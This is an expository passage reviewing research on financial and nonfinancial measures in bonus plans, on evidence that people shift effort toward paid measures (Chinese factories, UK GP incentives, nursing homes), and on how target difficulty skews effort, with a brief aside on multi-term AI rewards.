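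### What predicts the weight on nonfinancial measures

Most of the evidence concerns chief executives (CEOs), because listed US companies have to describe CEO pay in the *proxy statement* they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. In *The choice of performance measures in annual bonus contracts*, Ittner, Larcker and Rajan (1997) found that CEO bonuses put more weight on nonfinancial measures, relative to financial ones, in firms that faced more regulation, followed an innovation-oriented strategy, had adopted strategic quality programmes, or had noisier financial results.

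Banker and Datar's formula predicts the result for noise, since a measure's best weight falls as its variance rises. The results for innovation and quality programmes have more to do with congruity, since much of the programmes' benefit arrives too late for this year's profit. Regulation also fits, though less directly, because a regulator can link a utility's permitted prices to reliability or customer satisfaction, which gives the owner a financial reason to care about them.

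Ittner and colleagues also tested whether CEOs with influence over the board favor nonfinancial goals because directors can score them generously. They found no support for this, as CEOs with more influence over their directors were no more likely to have nonfinancial measures in their bonuses.

Firms with noisy profits differ from other firms in many ways, so comparisons across firms leave room for other explanations. *Do Informative Stock Prices Simplify Executive Compensation?* (Bennett, Garvey and colleagues, 2019) came closer to an experiment by studying what happens when investors pull money out of mutual funds. The funds have to sell shares, which moves share prices for reasons unrelated to the companies and makes those prices a worse measure of the CEO's work. Under this selling pressure, CEO pay became more complex and depended more on accounting results, comparisons with other firms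 and long-term share performance. Boards apparently spread pay across more measures when one of them deteriorated, as the theory recommends. The greater reliance on long-term share performance makes sense because temporary selling distorts a price much less over several years than over one.

Car dealerships match the theory most closely. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentive System Design* (Gibbs, Merchant, Van der Stede and Vargus, 2009) examined dealership managers' bonuses and rated the measures for risk, distortion and ease of manipulation. Dealerships gave the most weight to the measures that did best on these properties. They were more likely to add a second or third bonus when its measure could offset distortion or manipulation in the first. For example, a manager who earns a bonus on the number of cars sold can sell more by giving up profit on each car, and a second bonus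 on gross profit discourages this. The dealerships added measures to correct flaws in the main one rather than to cover everything that matters.

### Managers who may soon leave

The theory in the previous section covers a single period, so it doesn't account for a manager who may leave before the next one. A hotel manager who expects to leave by Christmas gains nothing from staff training that improves results the following summer. If the owner wants the training done, the bonus has to reward something visible this year, such as staff retention.

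In *Employment Horizon and the Choice of Performance Measures*, Matejka, Merchant and Van der Stede (2007) tested this with loss-making firms, reasoning that their CEOs are more likely to be fired or to look for another job. They read the 2001 proxy statements of 869 firms with CEO bonus plans and noted whether each plan mentioned a nonfinancial measure. They then estimated how likely a plan was to mention one, adjusting for firm size, the quality of the earnings figures and other differences.

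| Firm's recent record | Plans that mentioned nonfinancial measures | Estimated likelihood after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Highly profitable | 37% | 29% |
| 1 year of losses | 30% | 42% |
| 2 years | 31% | 43% |
| 3 years | 42% | 63% |
| 4 years | 44% | 69% |
| 5 years | 61% | 61% |

The pattern depends heavily on the adjustment. In the unadjusted figures, firms with one or two years of losses were less likely than highly profitable firms to use nonfinancial measures. The clearest part of the pattern is the rise in their use among firms with repeated losses.

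One reason for the gap between the columns is that losses give firms reasons to choose different measures. They make the CEO's departure more likely, which is an argument for forward-looking measures. They can also bring a firm close to bankruptcy, when its owners need cash and profit that year. Financial distress lowered the estimated likelihood by about 20%. Ittner and colleagues had found no effect of distress, but the effect in the later study is what we would expect from congruity.

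A proxy statement can mention a measure without showing how much weight it carries, so Matejka and colleagues surveyed 141 firms and business units about how heavily nonfinancial measures counted in evaluations and bonus formulas. Those that expected losses to persist, or worried about keeping their managers, put more emphasis on nonfinancial measures.

### Bonus plans for workers

The theory fits plans for ordinary employees less well. *Determinants of Performance Measure Choices in Worker Incentive Plans* (Ittner and Larcker, 2002) uses an early-1990s survey of 607 US plans for nonmanagement staff. Accounting results were the most common measure (52% of plans), followed by quality (48%), cost control, output, productivity, safety and attendance. The survey didn't collect weights, so the study explains which measures appear in a plan but not how much they count.

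Some of the choices depend on how well a measure tracks the work. Plans that supported a programme of continuous improvement were more likely to use quality, cost and output measures, which track that work closely. Utilities made heavy use of safety measures. With other factors held constant, the estimates imply that the odds of a plan including one were about fifty times as high for utilities as for other firms, though only 6% of the sample were utilities. Manufacturing plants used quality measures less often than service operations did, which surprised Ittner and Larcker, given how much had been written about quality in manufacturing.

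The number of people and sites a plan covered best predicted which measures it used. Leaving out those variables typically reduced the statistical models' explanatory power by 38%, compared with 14% for the variables representing the measures' informativeness. Broad plans relied on accounting results, while plans for a single plant or department used more quality and productivity measures. Informativeness could still explain this pattern, because a plan that covers drivers, clerks and machinists can hardly pay all of them for the same specific task, and profit is one of the few results they share.

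The choice of measures also depended on why a firm had a plan. Firms that wanted to improve communication and teamwork chose quality, productivity and safety measures. Plans designed by management alone used accounting results more often, and Ittner and Larcker suspect that managers were passing their own incentives on to their employees. Plans that covered union members relied less on accounting results and more on productivity and safety, which members can influence themselves. None of these factors appear in a model where a single owner picks the weights to get the most valuable effort.

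### What large companies do now

Of the 250 largest US companies by market value, 93% calculate executives' annual bonuses by formula, up from 83% six years earlier. These figures come from the pay consultancy FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* (2025), which mostly describes plans for 2024. Companies most often use two financial measures (38%), followed by three (28%) and one (20%). Some kind of profit appears in 93% of the plans and revenue in 55%. Four-fifths of the companies also have a nonfinancial component.

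Estimates of the usual weights differ. FW Cook reports an average of 83% financial and 17% nonfinancial. *What Companies Reward*, a study by Hodgson and Jones for the business research group The Conference Board, gives a typical split of 70:30 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and 75:25 for the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller ones. The figures are compatible because Hodgson and Jones count only companies that use both kinds of measure and disclose the weights, while FW Cook's average includes formula plans that give nonfinancial measures no weight. If 57% of companies gave nonfinancial measures a 30% weight and the rest gave them none, the average would be 17%.

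Some companies that give nonfinancial measures zero weight still use them in a *modifier*, which raises or lowers the whole bonus after the formula has produced a figure. Apple introduced one worth 10% in 2020, according to Fortune (2025). Among companies with strategic goals in their plans, the share that use them as modifiers rose from 18% to 27% in three years. Because a modifier has no weight in the formula, a table of weights understates how much nonfinancial results can affect pay.

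The differences between industries look much as they did in the 1990s. Hodgson and Jones report that nonfinancial measures make up more than a third of the assessment in energy and utilities, and FW Cook finds that some companies in these industries and in real estate weight them as high as 40% or 50%. Safety is a large part of the reason, since utilities and energy companies are regulated and a serious accident can cost them far more than a poor quarter.

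Companies with revenue under $100 million are the most extreme case. In 2025, 62% of them based the annual bonus entirely on nonfinancial measures, and only 7% entirely on financial ones. Many biotechnology firms have nothing to sell yet, so they run at a loss, and the size of that loss is a poor guide to whether the drug works. Clinical and regulatory milestones respond to the CEO's effort and profit doesn't, so sensitivity clearly favors the milestones.

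Long-term plans, which typically pay out in shares after several years, rarely include nonfinancial measures, even though these measures are meant to reflect long-run performance. The theory offers a reasonable explanation. A happy guest's next booking doesn't show up in this year's profit but does show up in profit over three years, so a separate guest score adds less the longer a plan runs.

The stability of the averages is harder to explain. The average nonfinancial weight in FW Cook's reports was 17% for 2018, 20% for 2021 and 17% for 2024. The pandemic fell in the middle of that period and made profit a much noisier signal of managers' performance, but the average weight rose only three percentage points, though in the predicted direction.

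Copying may account for some of this stability. In *Complexity of CEO Compensation Packages*, Albuquerque, Carter and colleagues (2024) found that a firm's CEO contract tends to be more complex when its peers' contracts are, and when the firm uses pay consultants. Complexity was also higher in firms with more institutional investors and in years when the guidelines of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) used more pay-related terms. ISS is a *proxy adviser*, a firm that advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. Adding these outside influences to a model based on the firm, its CEO and its governance raised by more than half the share of variation in complexity that the model explained.

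### The rise and retreat of environmental and social targets

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures illustrate outside pressure well, because firms added them quickly and have dropped some of them almost as fast. Between 2020 and 2021, the share of S&P 500 companies that tied executive pay to diversity goals rose from 35% to 51%, and the share that tied it to carbon or other emissions goals rose from 10% to 19%, according to Fortune (2022). Boards in the survey behind those figures said their main reason was to "signal that ESG is a priority", which is not a function of measures in the multitask model.

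Diversity goals then became less common. FW Cook found them at 79% of the large companies with ESG measures in 2023 and at 57% in 2025. A third of the companies that had used them for two years renamed them, for example by replacing "diversity" with "culture of inclusion". WTW (2026), another consultancy, links the decline to court rulings and presidential executive orders. In Europe the share fell only from 59% to 56%, although a further 18% of companies had announced plans to remove the goals. Companies reduced the weight on diversity after the politics changed, and nothing suggests that it had become harder to measure. ESG measures as a whole have held up, and 76% of S&P 500 companies still use at least one.

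Executives seldom miss their ESG targets. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance*, examined the plans S&P 500 companies disclosed in the 2023 proxy season. Executives missed all of their financial targets 22% of the time, but of the 247 firms that disclosed ESG results, only 6 (2%) reported a miss on every ESG target. Companies that did badly on ESG may have been less willing to disclose it, so the true rate could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to match the rate for financial targets.

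Badawi and Bartlett found that meeting the targets did not go with improvements in the firms' ESG scores. Firms with ESG-linked pay also faced more opposition in *say-on-pay* votes, in which shareholders approve or reject executive pay. Badawi and Bartlett conclude that weak oversight is a more likely explanation for executives meeting the targets than strong ESG performance. This seems to conflict with the 1997 finding on powerful CEOs, but the earlier study was about who gets nonfinancial measures, and this one is about how easy the targets are. A firm can have good reasons for including a measure and still set a target that nobody misses, which makes the payment much like salary.

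*Beyond ESG* (Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober, 2026) challenges the multitask model most directly. It classified the measures in CEO contracts at 10,636 firms in 34 countries between 2011 and 2021, and found that firms often chose environmental and social measures in areas where they had recently done well. If boards used measures to direct attention to neglected work, these measures would appear where a firm was doing badly. New measures of every type, including financial ones, tended to follow a year of heavy dissent over pay.

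To test whether firms add measures to persuade shareholders or to design better contracts, one study used the way ISS picks the peer companies against which it judges a firm's pay. ISS's algorithm selects peers by industry and size, so some companies barely make the list while nearly identical ones barely miss it. If a firm were copying sensible practice among similar companies, both groups should influence it equally. The companies that made the list had more influence on which measures the firm added. Firms that had more measures because of this influence later won more support in say-on-pay votes and received fewer shareholder proposals.

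This also helps explain the voting pattern in Badawi and Bartlett's sample. If firms add measures after shareholders revolt, firms with ESG pay will tend to have discontented shareholders, even when adding the measures increases their support.

The result about existing strengths is weaker evidence against the theory than Gantchev and colleagues suggest. Under the multitask model, an owner should consider what each task is worth, how well it can be measured and what else competes for the same effort, and none of these is the same as past neglect. A company with a good safety record that is about to raise the weight on profit has good reason to start paying for safety too. The study also lacks data on weights, so it counts a token measure the same as one worth 30% of the bonus. The influence of ISS's list is much harder to explain if boards only want to direct effort.

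Researchers still disagree about whether the measures change anything. In *Should executives be paid for their ESG performance?*, Klement describes work by Shira Cohen and colleagues on more than 9,000 companies, in which ESG results improved over time after firms linked pay to them. Gantchev and colleagues find that a firm's overall environmental and social performance doesn't improve, even where a measure is associated with better results on the objective it covers. The findings could both be true if results improve on the objective tied to pay but worsen on others.

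### Whether wider measurement pays

Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003), in *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, surveyed 140 US financial services firms about how they measured performance and compared the answers with the firms' accounting results and share returns. Firms that used the balanced scorecard were more satisfied with their measurement systems than non-users, but scorecard use had almost no association with accounting results or share returns.

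The study by Ittner and colleagues is weaker evidence against the scorecard than it seems, because the firms that claimed to use one may have differed from the others mainly in name. They put about as much emphasis on nonfinancial measures as the other firms did, and made little use of the causal models linking leading to lagging indicators that Kaplan and Norton regard as the scorecard's foundation. Firms that actually used a broader set of measures than competitors with similar strategies had higher share returns over one and three years, but not a higher return on assets or faster sales growth. The survey also covered goal setting, investment decisions and other uses besides pay, so the higher returns may come more from better information than from better incentives.

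Cho and Ibrahim (2022), in *Non-financial Performance Measures and Pay-Performance Sensitivity*, studied 3,933 yearly observations of S&P 500 firms from 1994 to 2010. Bonuses followed changes in shareholder wealth more closely in firms that combined nonfinancial with financial measures, and the link grew stronger as the nonfinancial weight rose. Cho and Ibrahim interpret this as a sign of better-aligned incentives, but it might also reflect generous scoring in good years. Much of the effect came from individual goals such as leadership, and a board may well rate the CEO's leadership higher when the share price is up.

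More recent data point the other way. Harrington and Reilly (2026), in *Short-Term Incentive Metrics*, examined annual CEO bonuses in the S&P 1500 from 2018 to 2025 for ISS-Corporate, an affiliate of the proxy adviser ISS. Plans with more measures paid out more, with a noticeable increase at four measures. Shareholder returns were not consistently higher at companies with more measures, and they trended downward at those with six or more. Over the period, plans with one to three measures became nearly 15% less common, while those with six or more became almost 26% more common.

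Splitting a bonus across more measures makes the payout steadier, but it doesn't by itself raise the average. A higher average requires either easier targets on the added measures or better years at the companies that add them, and there is no sign of better years in the share returns. Easier targets would also fit with Badawi and Bartlett's 2%. Harrington and Reilly suggest that boards may want steady payouts to keep their executives through bad periods, but they caution that the pattern doesn't establish a cause. One year's share return is also a rough measure of a CEO's performance.

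Albuquerque and colleagues measured complexity more broadly, at 1,307 firms from 2006 to 2019. They gave each CEO contract a point for every type of pay, every measure, every period over which the firm assessed a measure, and every kind of condition attached, such as beating a competitor. The average score doubled in those years. Firms with higher scores had lower accounting and stock-market performance afterwards, mainly where the complexity came from outside influences such as consultants and peers. They warn against reading this result as causal, since a board that foresees trouble may write a more complicated contract. Bennett and colleagues also found that greater complexity went with lower return on assets later, and with more perks and excess pay.

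The link between complex pay and worse results was weaker when a contract's measures were highly correlated. Albuquerque and colleagues see this as evidence that complexity strains a CEO's attention, which is less of a problem when the measures move together. The multitask model predicts the same pattern even for a CEO with unlimited attention, because the CEO doesn't have to divide effort between measures that rise together. *Executive Compensation Complexity and Firm Performance* (2024) provides some evidence for the attention explanation. It also links complex pay to worse results, and finds that more cognitively complex CEOs cope with it better.

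If extra measures do harm by overloading a person's attention, that is no reason to expect trouble from an AI reward with six terms, because a training run adds up its terms exactly, however many there are. But if the harm comes from measures that compete with one another, a model trained on six competing terms could well have the same problem.

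## Evidence that people move effort toward what is measured and paid

Comparing firms that chose their own bonus plans can't establish that a plan changed what people did. To show that, researchers need to compare people whose pay was changed with similar people whose pay wasn't, and also track the work that the new pay leaves out, but few studies do both.

### A bonus for quantity alone

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) ran a clean test in five clock and electronics factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, they report offering 126 workers a temporary bonus for output while secretly checking the quality of what they made.

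The workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks, fitting components into clock modules and winding metal thread. Their factories counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the goods and did not record who made each item, so workers had no reason to think anyone could trace a defect to them. The researchers' inspectors checked every item, in a separate room or after the workers had gone home, and recorded each person's mistakes by the hour.

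A session usually ran for three days, and the first day served as a baseline. On the second day, a random half of the workers received a letter promising a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped on the third day. The target averaged 24% above normal output, and workers had reached it in only 12% of baseline hours. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay.

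Output rose 25.6% above the baseline with the bonus and 9.4% with the letter alone, so the money accounts for 16.2 percentage points. The defect rate was 72.4% higher with the bonus than with the letter, but that figure overstates the damage. As a share of all possible mistakes, defects were 0.9% in the baseline hours, 1.2% in the letter rounds and 1.6% in the bonus rounds. A quarter of the hours had no defects, and since zero has no logarithm, Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every rate before estimating percentage changes. Going from no mistakes to one then counts as an enormous increase. They found the same pattern with the plain defect rate, so quality did fall, but output still rose after subtracting the defects. Whether the factories gained overall depends on how much a faulty alarm costs them after a customer buys it.

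The loss appeared only among workers whose normal pay was an hourly wage. In the table, the output columns give changes from the baseline.

| Normal pay | Output, letter only | Output, bonus | Defect rate, bonus compared with letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | +21.1% | +50.1% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +1.2% | +4.9% | No significant change |

Hong and colleagues kept this conclusion in the version they published in 2018.

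Hong and colleagues explain the difference with a form of the multitask model that assumes further effort gets harder at an accelerating rate. The hotel manager's cost of effort, which rises with the square of effort, wouldn't produce the difference, because a given increase in a weight would add the same amount of effort whatever the weight was before. Suppose that, for a worker at effort level $e$ on quantity, the cost of the next unit of effort is $e^2$, and each unit gives satisfaction worth 1. On an hourly wage the worker stops at $e=1$, and a bonus of 1.25 per unit raises that to 1.5. A worker who already earns a piece rate of 3 starts at $e=2$, and the same bonus raises effort only to about 2.29. The smaller increase in quantity also reduces care by less.

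In the same model, the piece-rate workers had already given up some quality before the bonus began, so their steady quality afterward doesn't show that piece rates are harmless. The experiment couldn't check for that earlier loss because the two kinds of factory used different tasks.

Hong and colleagues randomized who got the bonus first, but not who worked for a piece rate. Three factories paid by the hour and two by the piece, so the comparison between the rows of the table is weaker than the one between bonus and letter. The researchers chose supporting jobs that need little training, which makes it less likely that different sorts of people had ended up in the two groups, and the factories' managers saw no basic difference between the groups.

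Hourly workers raised their output by a fifth after receiving a short letter of encouragement, and Hong and colleagues found that the letter did not increase defects when they compared each worker's results across rounds. These workers could speed up somewhat without getting careless, but the bonus led them to work faster than that.

### Unpaid work that others can see

Most earlier studies found little or no loss of quality under output pay, and Hong and colleagues think this is because somebody could usually see the quality. Hossain and List had earlier offered quantity bonuses in one of the same factories, for tasks whose quality the managers could observe, and the workers didn't sacrifice quality for quantity.

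An experiment with academic referees shows the same shift of effort within a single job. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees for sending in their reports before the deadline, the reports arrived much faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knows their identities, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who don't, got slightly shorter.

Employers can also hold workers responsible for bad work. In the 1990s the windshield company Safelite switched its installers to a piece rate, and productivity rose by over 40% in a year. In *Multitasking at work*, a review of such studies, Bartel (2017) reports that quality fell until the company made installers repair their defective jobs before taking new ones.

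In some studies, rewarding one dimension of work did not harm the others, and sometimes improved them. In one experiment that Hong and colleagues review, workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage. In another, a generous piece rate led workers to improve quality even though they were not paid for it. Teachers' bonuses in Kenya and India raised results on the rewarded dimensions without harming the others. Hong and colleagues caution that some of these studies used temporary or irregular workers, so the results may not apply well to permanent jobs. Still, they are evidence that effort substitution is not automatic.

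### Many measures at once

A payer who worries about neglected work can measure and pay for more of it. The UK did this on a large scale in April 2004, when the National Health Service linked up to 25% of family doctors' income to the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which had 76 clinical measures and 70 others on organisation and patients' experience. A typical clinical measure was the share of diabetic patients with a recent blood pressure reading. For most measures, a practice began to earn points once it met the standard for 40% of the relevant patients, and it earned no more above an upper limit.

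In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They studied 23 activities that a pay-for-performance scheme paid for and 19 that it didn't, and compared doctors' performance on each with a projection of its trend over the three years to 2002–03. In the scheme's first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities were above projection, by between 1.2 and 37.7 percentage points, while the unpaid ones as a group matched theirs. By the third year, only 14 paid activities were still above projection, and the unpaid ones had fallen below it. Unpaid measurement tasks, such as testing cholesterol in patients with hypertension, were 5.6% below projection.

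Care that the scheme did not pay for kept improving, but more slowly than before. The share of heart patients with a blood sugar test on record rose from 27.5% in 2000–01 to 52.6% in 2002–03. On that trend it would have reached 95.5% by 2006–07, but it reached 85.9%. Growth that fast had to slow at some point, but Doran and colleagues used a scale that allows for ceilings, and their method predicted 2002–03 well when they tested it on the years before the scheme. However, the scheme began everywhere at once, so there were no unaffected practices to compare with.

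Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, pooled the studies that had enough data to estimate a trend. They also looked at what happened after the government stopped paying for many measures in 2014 and for all of them in Scotland in 2016. The table gives median differences from the earlier trend, in percentage points.

| What happened to the measure | Number of measures | After one year | After three years |
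|---|---|---|---|
| Payment began | 83 (72 at three years) | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never paid | 19 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment stopped | 31 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The middle row does not independently confirm Doran and colleagues, because it comes from a single study whose nine simple checks and ten treatments match theirs in number and kind. The decline is in the checks, which were 4.3 points behind trend after three years, compared with 0.2 points for the treatments. This fits the multitask model, since an unpaid blood test competes with the paid ones for the same few minutes of a consultation, while a decision to prescribe competes less for that time.

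The US programme that adjusts hospitals' payments for Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) has more than twenty measures, and most of the evidence on it compares the paid measures with each other. In *Moneyball in Medicare*, Norton, Lawton and Li (2020) calculated how much each of about 2,700 hospitals would gain by moving up a tenth of the national ranking on a given measure. For survival after a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia, the average gain was between $15,000 and $23,000. Hospitals improved more on the measures where they stood to gain more. The biggest difference was between having no incentive and having any. For heart attacks, over 30% of hospitals had no incentive, because a better survival rate wouldn't have changed their score.

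Part of this could be regression to the mean. A hospital's incentive depends on its current position, and a hospital that has an unusually bad year tends to recover regardless of what it is paid. Norton and colleagues adjust for each hospital's starting level, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues (2019), in *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program*, found that deaths within 30 days did not fall more at hospitals with more to lose over the programme's first four years. This is compatible with Norton and colleagues' finding if hospitals moved attention toward the conditions where it earned most without doing better overall. That explanation is a guess, because Norton and colleagues studied only four measures inside the scheme and no care outside it. Hong and colleagues also cite a 2010 study of US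 physician groups by Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, in which a scheme had no noticeable effect on rewarded or unrewarded care.

In *Incentives in the Public Sector*, Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2017) evaluated a bonus for both quantity and quality of work, which the UK's job centre agency piloted in 17 of its 90 districts from April 2002 to March 2003. All staff in a district (264 to 1,535 people) earned a bonus if the district hit at least two of five targets, and hitting all five added roughly 8% to pay. One target was for the number of people placed in jobs, which the agency tracked monthly for each office. The other four covered service to job seekers, service to employers, other office business, and fraud and error. The agency measured these through surveys, checks of sample cases and assessors posing as customers, and had results only for whole districts.

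On average, the bonus had no significant effect on job placements. In offices with fewer than 12 front-line staff, placements rose by about 21%, probably because colleagues there could see who wasn't doing their share. The three quality measures that Burgess and colleagues could track showed no consistent change. They suggest either that the quality targets were measured too loosely to motivate anyone, or that including them kept quality from falling while staff worked to increase placements.

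The second interpretation is hard to test with these data. A district had between 5 and 39 offices, so if a few small offices had become brusque with job seekers, the district's score would barely have changed. The placement result is also fragile, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance when the offices that were converting to a new format are excluded, and the study had no data from before the pilot.

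### Real work or better records

Five of the six paid activities that gained most in the first year of the doctors' scheme consisted of recording whether a patient smoked. A doctor who had always asked would have produced the same gain by starting to record the answer. However, Doran and colleagues found no consistent difference between results that practices recorded themselves and results from outside laboratories, which better note-taking should affect less.

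Ho and colleagues distinguish screening from health outcomes. Screening that needs a separate appointment, such as examining the feet of diabetic patients, was 24.3 points above trend after one year and 10.1 points above after three. Outcomes such as controlled blood pressure were only 2.6 points above trend after one year and 0.7 below it after three. Doctors did more tests, or recorded more of them, but patients' health hardly changed.

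When the payments stopped, the screening measures fell 46.1 points below trend within three years. Blood pressure control and similar results fell by 12.7 points. That drop could reflect real harm to patients, but it could also reflect missing records, since a reading that nobody enters can't count as controlled. Ho and colleagues say that they couldn't separate the two. Either way, doctors reacted quickly. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, a study of patients with serious mental illness, found that checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use changed immediately when the payments ended and again when they returned.

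Performance fell much less when doctors swapped one set of incentives for another. In the London borough of Tower Hamlets, 29 of 36 practices left the national scheme for a local one meant to promote more rounded care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found a small but statistically significant drop in those practices' results on the national measures.

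Nursing homes offer evidence on measures that carry no bonus. In 2002 the US government began publishing some of its quality measures for each home, first in six states and then nationwide, while inspectors went on checking other aspects of care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published scores improved and the unpublished ones got worse. Homes with better published scores could attract more residents, since demand for places began to respond to those scores. Lu found no sign that the homes had cut spending on quality, so they seem to have shifted existing staff time and money toward the published measures. Bartel points out that we can't tell from the data whether residents were worse off as a result.

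Later ratings relied partly on what nursing homes reported about themselves. Brookings' *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016) shows that the share of homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35% in 2009 to 55% in 2013. In the self-reported quality category, the share with one star fell from about 20% to under 10%. *Under pressure* (2019) examined homes that didn't improve as their ratings implied. It found little evidence that poor hiring was the reason and called false reporting a strong possibility, though it had no direct evidence of this.

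Inspections are harder to fake, but nursing homes can still prepare for them. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes actually improved strongly on several core aspects of care around an inspection, but nearly all of the improvement vanished as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings therefore overstated everyday care, though they still predicted which homes were better.

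### When effort shifts, and for whom

The most important factor seems to be whether the neglected work is visible to whoever controls the reward. The unpaid half of the doctors' work could slip, even though every practice kept electronic records, because after 2004 the authorities collected practices' results only for the activities in the scheme. In the nursing homes, inspectors could see the unpublished measures, but the families whose choices brought in the money could not.

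Spare capacity also matters, because people who could easily do more can respond to a bonus without taking effort from their other work, at least for a while, as the doctors did in their first year. A twelve-month pilot can therefore miss the losses in other work. Where that work is unmeasured and people are already busy, the losses depend on how large the new incentive is compared with the old one, and the factory and hospital results both suggest that introducing an incentive where there was none has the largest effect. The losses also differ between people. Fryer and Holden found that paying American students for doing well academically led low achievers, but not high achievers, to neglect other things.

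Little of this evidence is about managers, although Bartel thinks that they, like lawyers and software engineers, are more prone to the problem because their jobs leave so much to judgement. The most direct case in that review is an international law firm that had paid its partners only for the hours they billed to clients. Partners hoarded billable work and had no reason to train junior lawyers. When the firm lowered the commission and added a bonus for other activities, partners billed fewer hours and spent more time on those activities. Their teams took over some of the billable work, and the profits from it rose in the short term, but the researchers couldn't estimate the long-term effect. The firm had also chosen the new plan itself, to address a problem it already knew about.

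There have been experiments on managers, including one at a retail bank, and a distributor of heating and plumbing products put its branch managers on a scorecard in one division but not in another. Both studies mainly measured profit, which doesn't show which tasks the managers dropped. The hospital and nursing-home studies may be a better guide to managers than they seem, since someone in charge had to decide where the nurses' hours went. But they show what an organisation did under pressure from payers and customers, not how any one manager responded to the weights in a personal bonus plan.

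## Why equal weights do not produce equal effort

The multitask formulas for dividing effort assume that pay rises steadily with effort. Most bonus plans instead set a target for each measure, so the firm can influence effort through the difficulty of the target as well as the weight. The hotel manager gave up on profit in March because of the target, even though profit determined half the bonus.

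### The chance of hitting a target

*Balancing difficulty of performance targets* (Matějka and Ray, 2017) adds targets to a two-task model. For each measure $i$, the owner sets a target $t_i$ and a weight $w_i$, the share of the total bonus $b$ tied to that measure. The manager's score is effort plus luck, $e_i+\varepsilon_i$. The manager earns $w_ib$ if the score reaches the target and nothing for that measure otherwise.

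Luck averages zero, and a bell-shaped curve $g$ gives its density, meaning how likely luck is to land near each value. One more unit of effort raises the chance of hitting the target by $g(e_i-t_i)$, the height of the curve at the gap between effort and target. The extra unit is therefore worth $w_ib\,g(e_i-t_i)$ on average. If effort costs the manager $\tfrac12c_ie_i^2$, the extra unit costs $c_ie_i$. The manager stops where the two are equal, which gives

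$$e_i = \frac{w_i\,b}{c_i}\;g(e_i-t_i)$$

Two measures with the same weight and the same cost get equal effort only if the curve is equally high at both gaps.

Suppose the hotel's owner scores cost control and guest care out of 100 and offers $6,000 for each target met. Without any special effort, both scores would average 70, and luck follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 12 points. A unit of effort adds one point to a score, and $c_i$ is $50 for both tasks. The target for cost control is 74. The table shows three targets the owner might set for guest care.

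| Target for guest care | Chance with no effort | Gain in chance from one more unit | Effort the manager chooses | Chance at that effort | Average bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 94% | 0.8 points | 1 | 95% | $5,700 |
| 74 | 37% | 3.3 points | 4 | 50% | $3,000 |
| 91 | 4% | 0.8 points | 1 | 5% | $290 |

With a target of 74 on both measures, the manager puts four units of effort into each. If the guest-care target is 91, an extra unit of effort on cost control raises the chance of hitting the cost target four times as much as an extra unit on guest care raises the chance of hitting the guest-care target. The manager then puts four units into cost control and one into guest care, although the weights are equal. A guest-care target of 51 has the same effect, because the manager will almost certainly hit it anyway.

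The two tasks don't compete in this example. If they did, with $k=0.5$ as in the earlier tables, the manager would do no guest care under a target of either 51 or 91.

Correcting the imbalance with the weights would be expensive for the owner. To get four units of guest care with a target of 91, the payment for hitting it would have to rise from $6,000 to about $16,400. With an easy target of 51, it would have to rise to about $37,800, because each unit of effort makes the target more likely to be hit and leaves less for the next unit to add. Moving the target to 74 would get the same four units with the original $6,000.

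Noise lowers effort here even if the manager doesn't mind risk. If luck in the guest score had a standard deviation of 24 instead of 12, the manager would put in only two units of effort for a target of 74, because the manager's work would be less likely to decide whether the score met the target.

Many plans pay on a sliding scale between a minimum and a maximum, as the hotel's first contract did. Matějka and Ray mention that their model extends to such plans with the same lessons.

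### Why a firm might want lopsided targets

In the table, targets of 51 and 91 produce the same effort at very different cost. Matějka and Ray prove that this holds generally. Except when the target equals the manager's effort, a hard target can produce the same effort as an easy one that is equally far from that effort. Raising an easy target increases effort, and raising a hard one reduces it.

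Whether the firm sets easy or hard targets then depends on how much it needs to pay. A manager with good offers elsewhere will stay only if they expect a high total income, and a firm that can't easily change salaries can provide it by making the targets easy. When the manager has few alternatives, the firm can save money by setting hard targets. The effect is largest on the measures with the largest weights, so Matějka and Ray predict that heavily weighted targets will be easy in firms worried about losing managers and hard in firms that are not.

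They tested this with surveys of American accountants in senior company jobs, most of them chief financial officers. An earlier draft of the study, *Balancing Incentive Weights and Difficulty of Performance Targets* (Matějka and Ray, 2014), used answers from 1,217 companies and business units, with median sales of $100 million. Respondents reported what share of their target bonus depended on each kind of target and estimated their chance of meeting it.

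Fifty-five percent of the plans had only one objective target, 26% had two and 19% had three or more. Financial targets accounted for 65% of the bonus on average, and nonfinancial ones for about 14%. Most of the rest depended on a superior's judgement.

| Kind of target | Average chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| Financial | 69% |
| Customers and strategy | 73% |
| Operations | 75% |
| Accounting and information systems | 77% |
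| Financing and investor relations | 79% |
| Teamwork | 79% |

Because different companies use different targets, Matějka and Ray also compared targets within the same company. Operations, accounting, financing and teamwork targets were all easier than the company's own financial targets, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Customer targets were not significantly easier.

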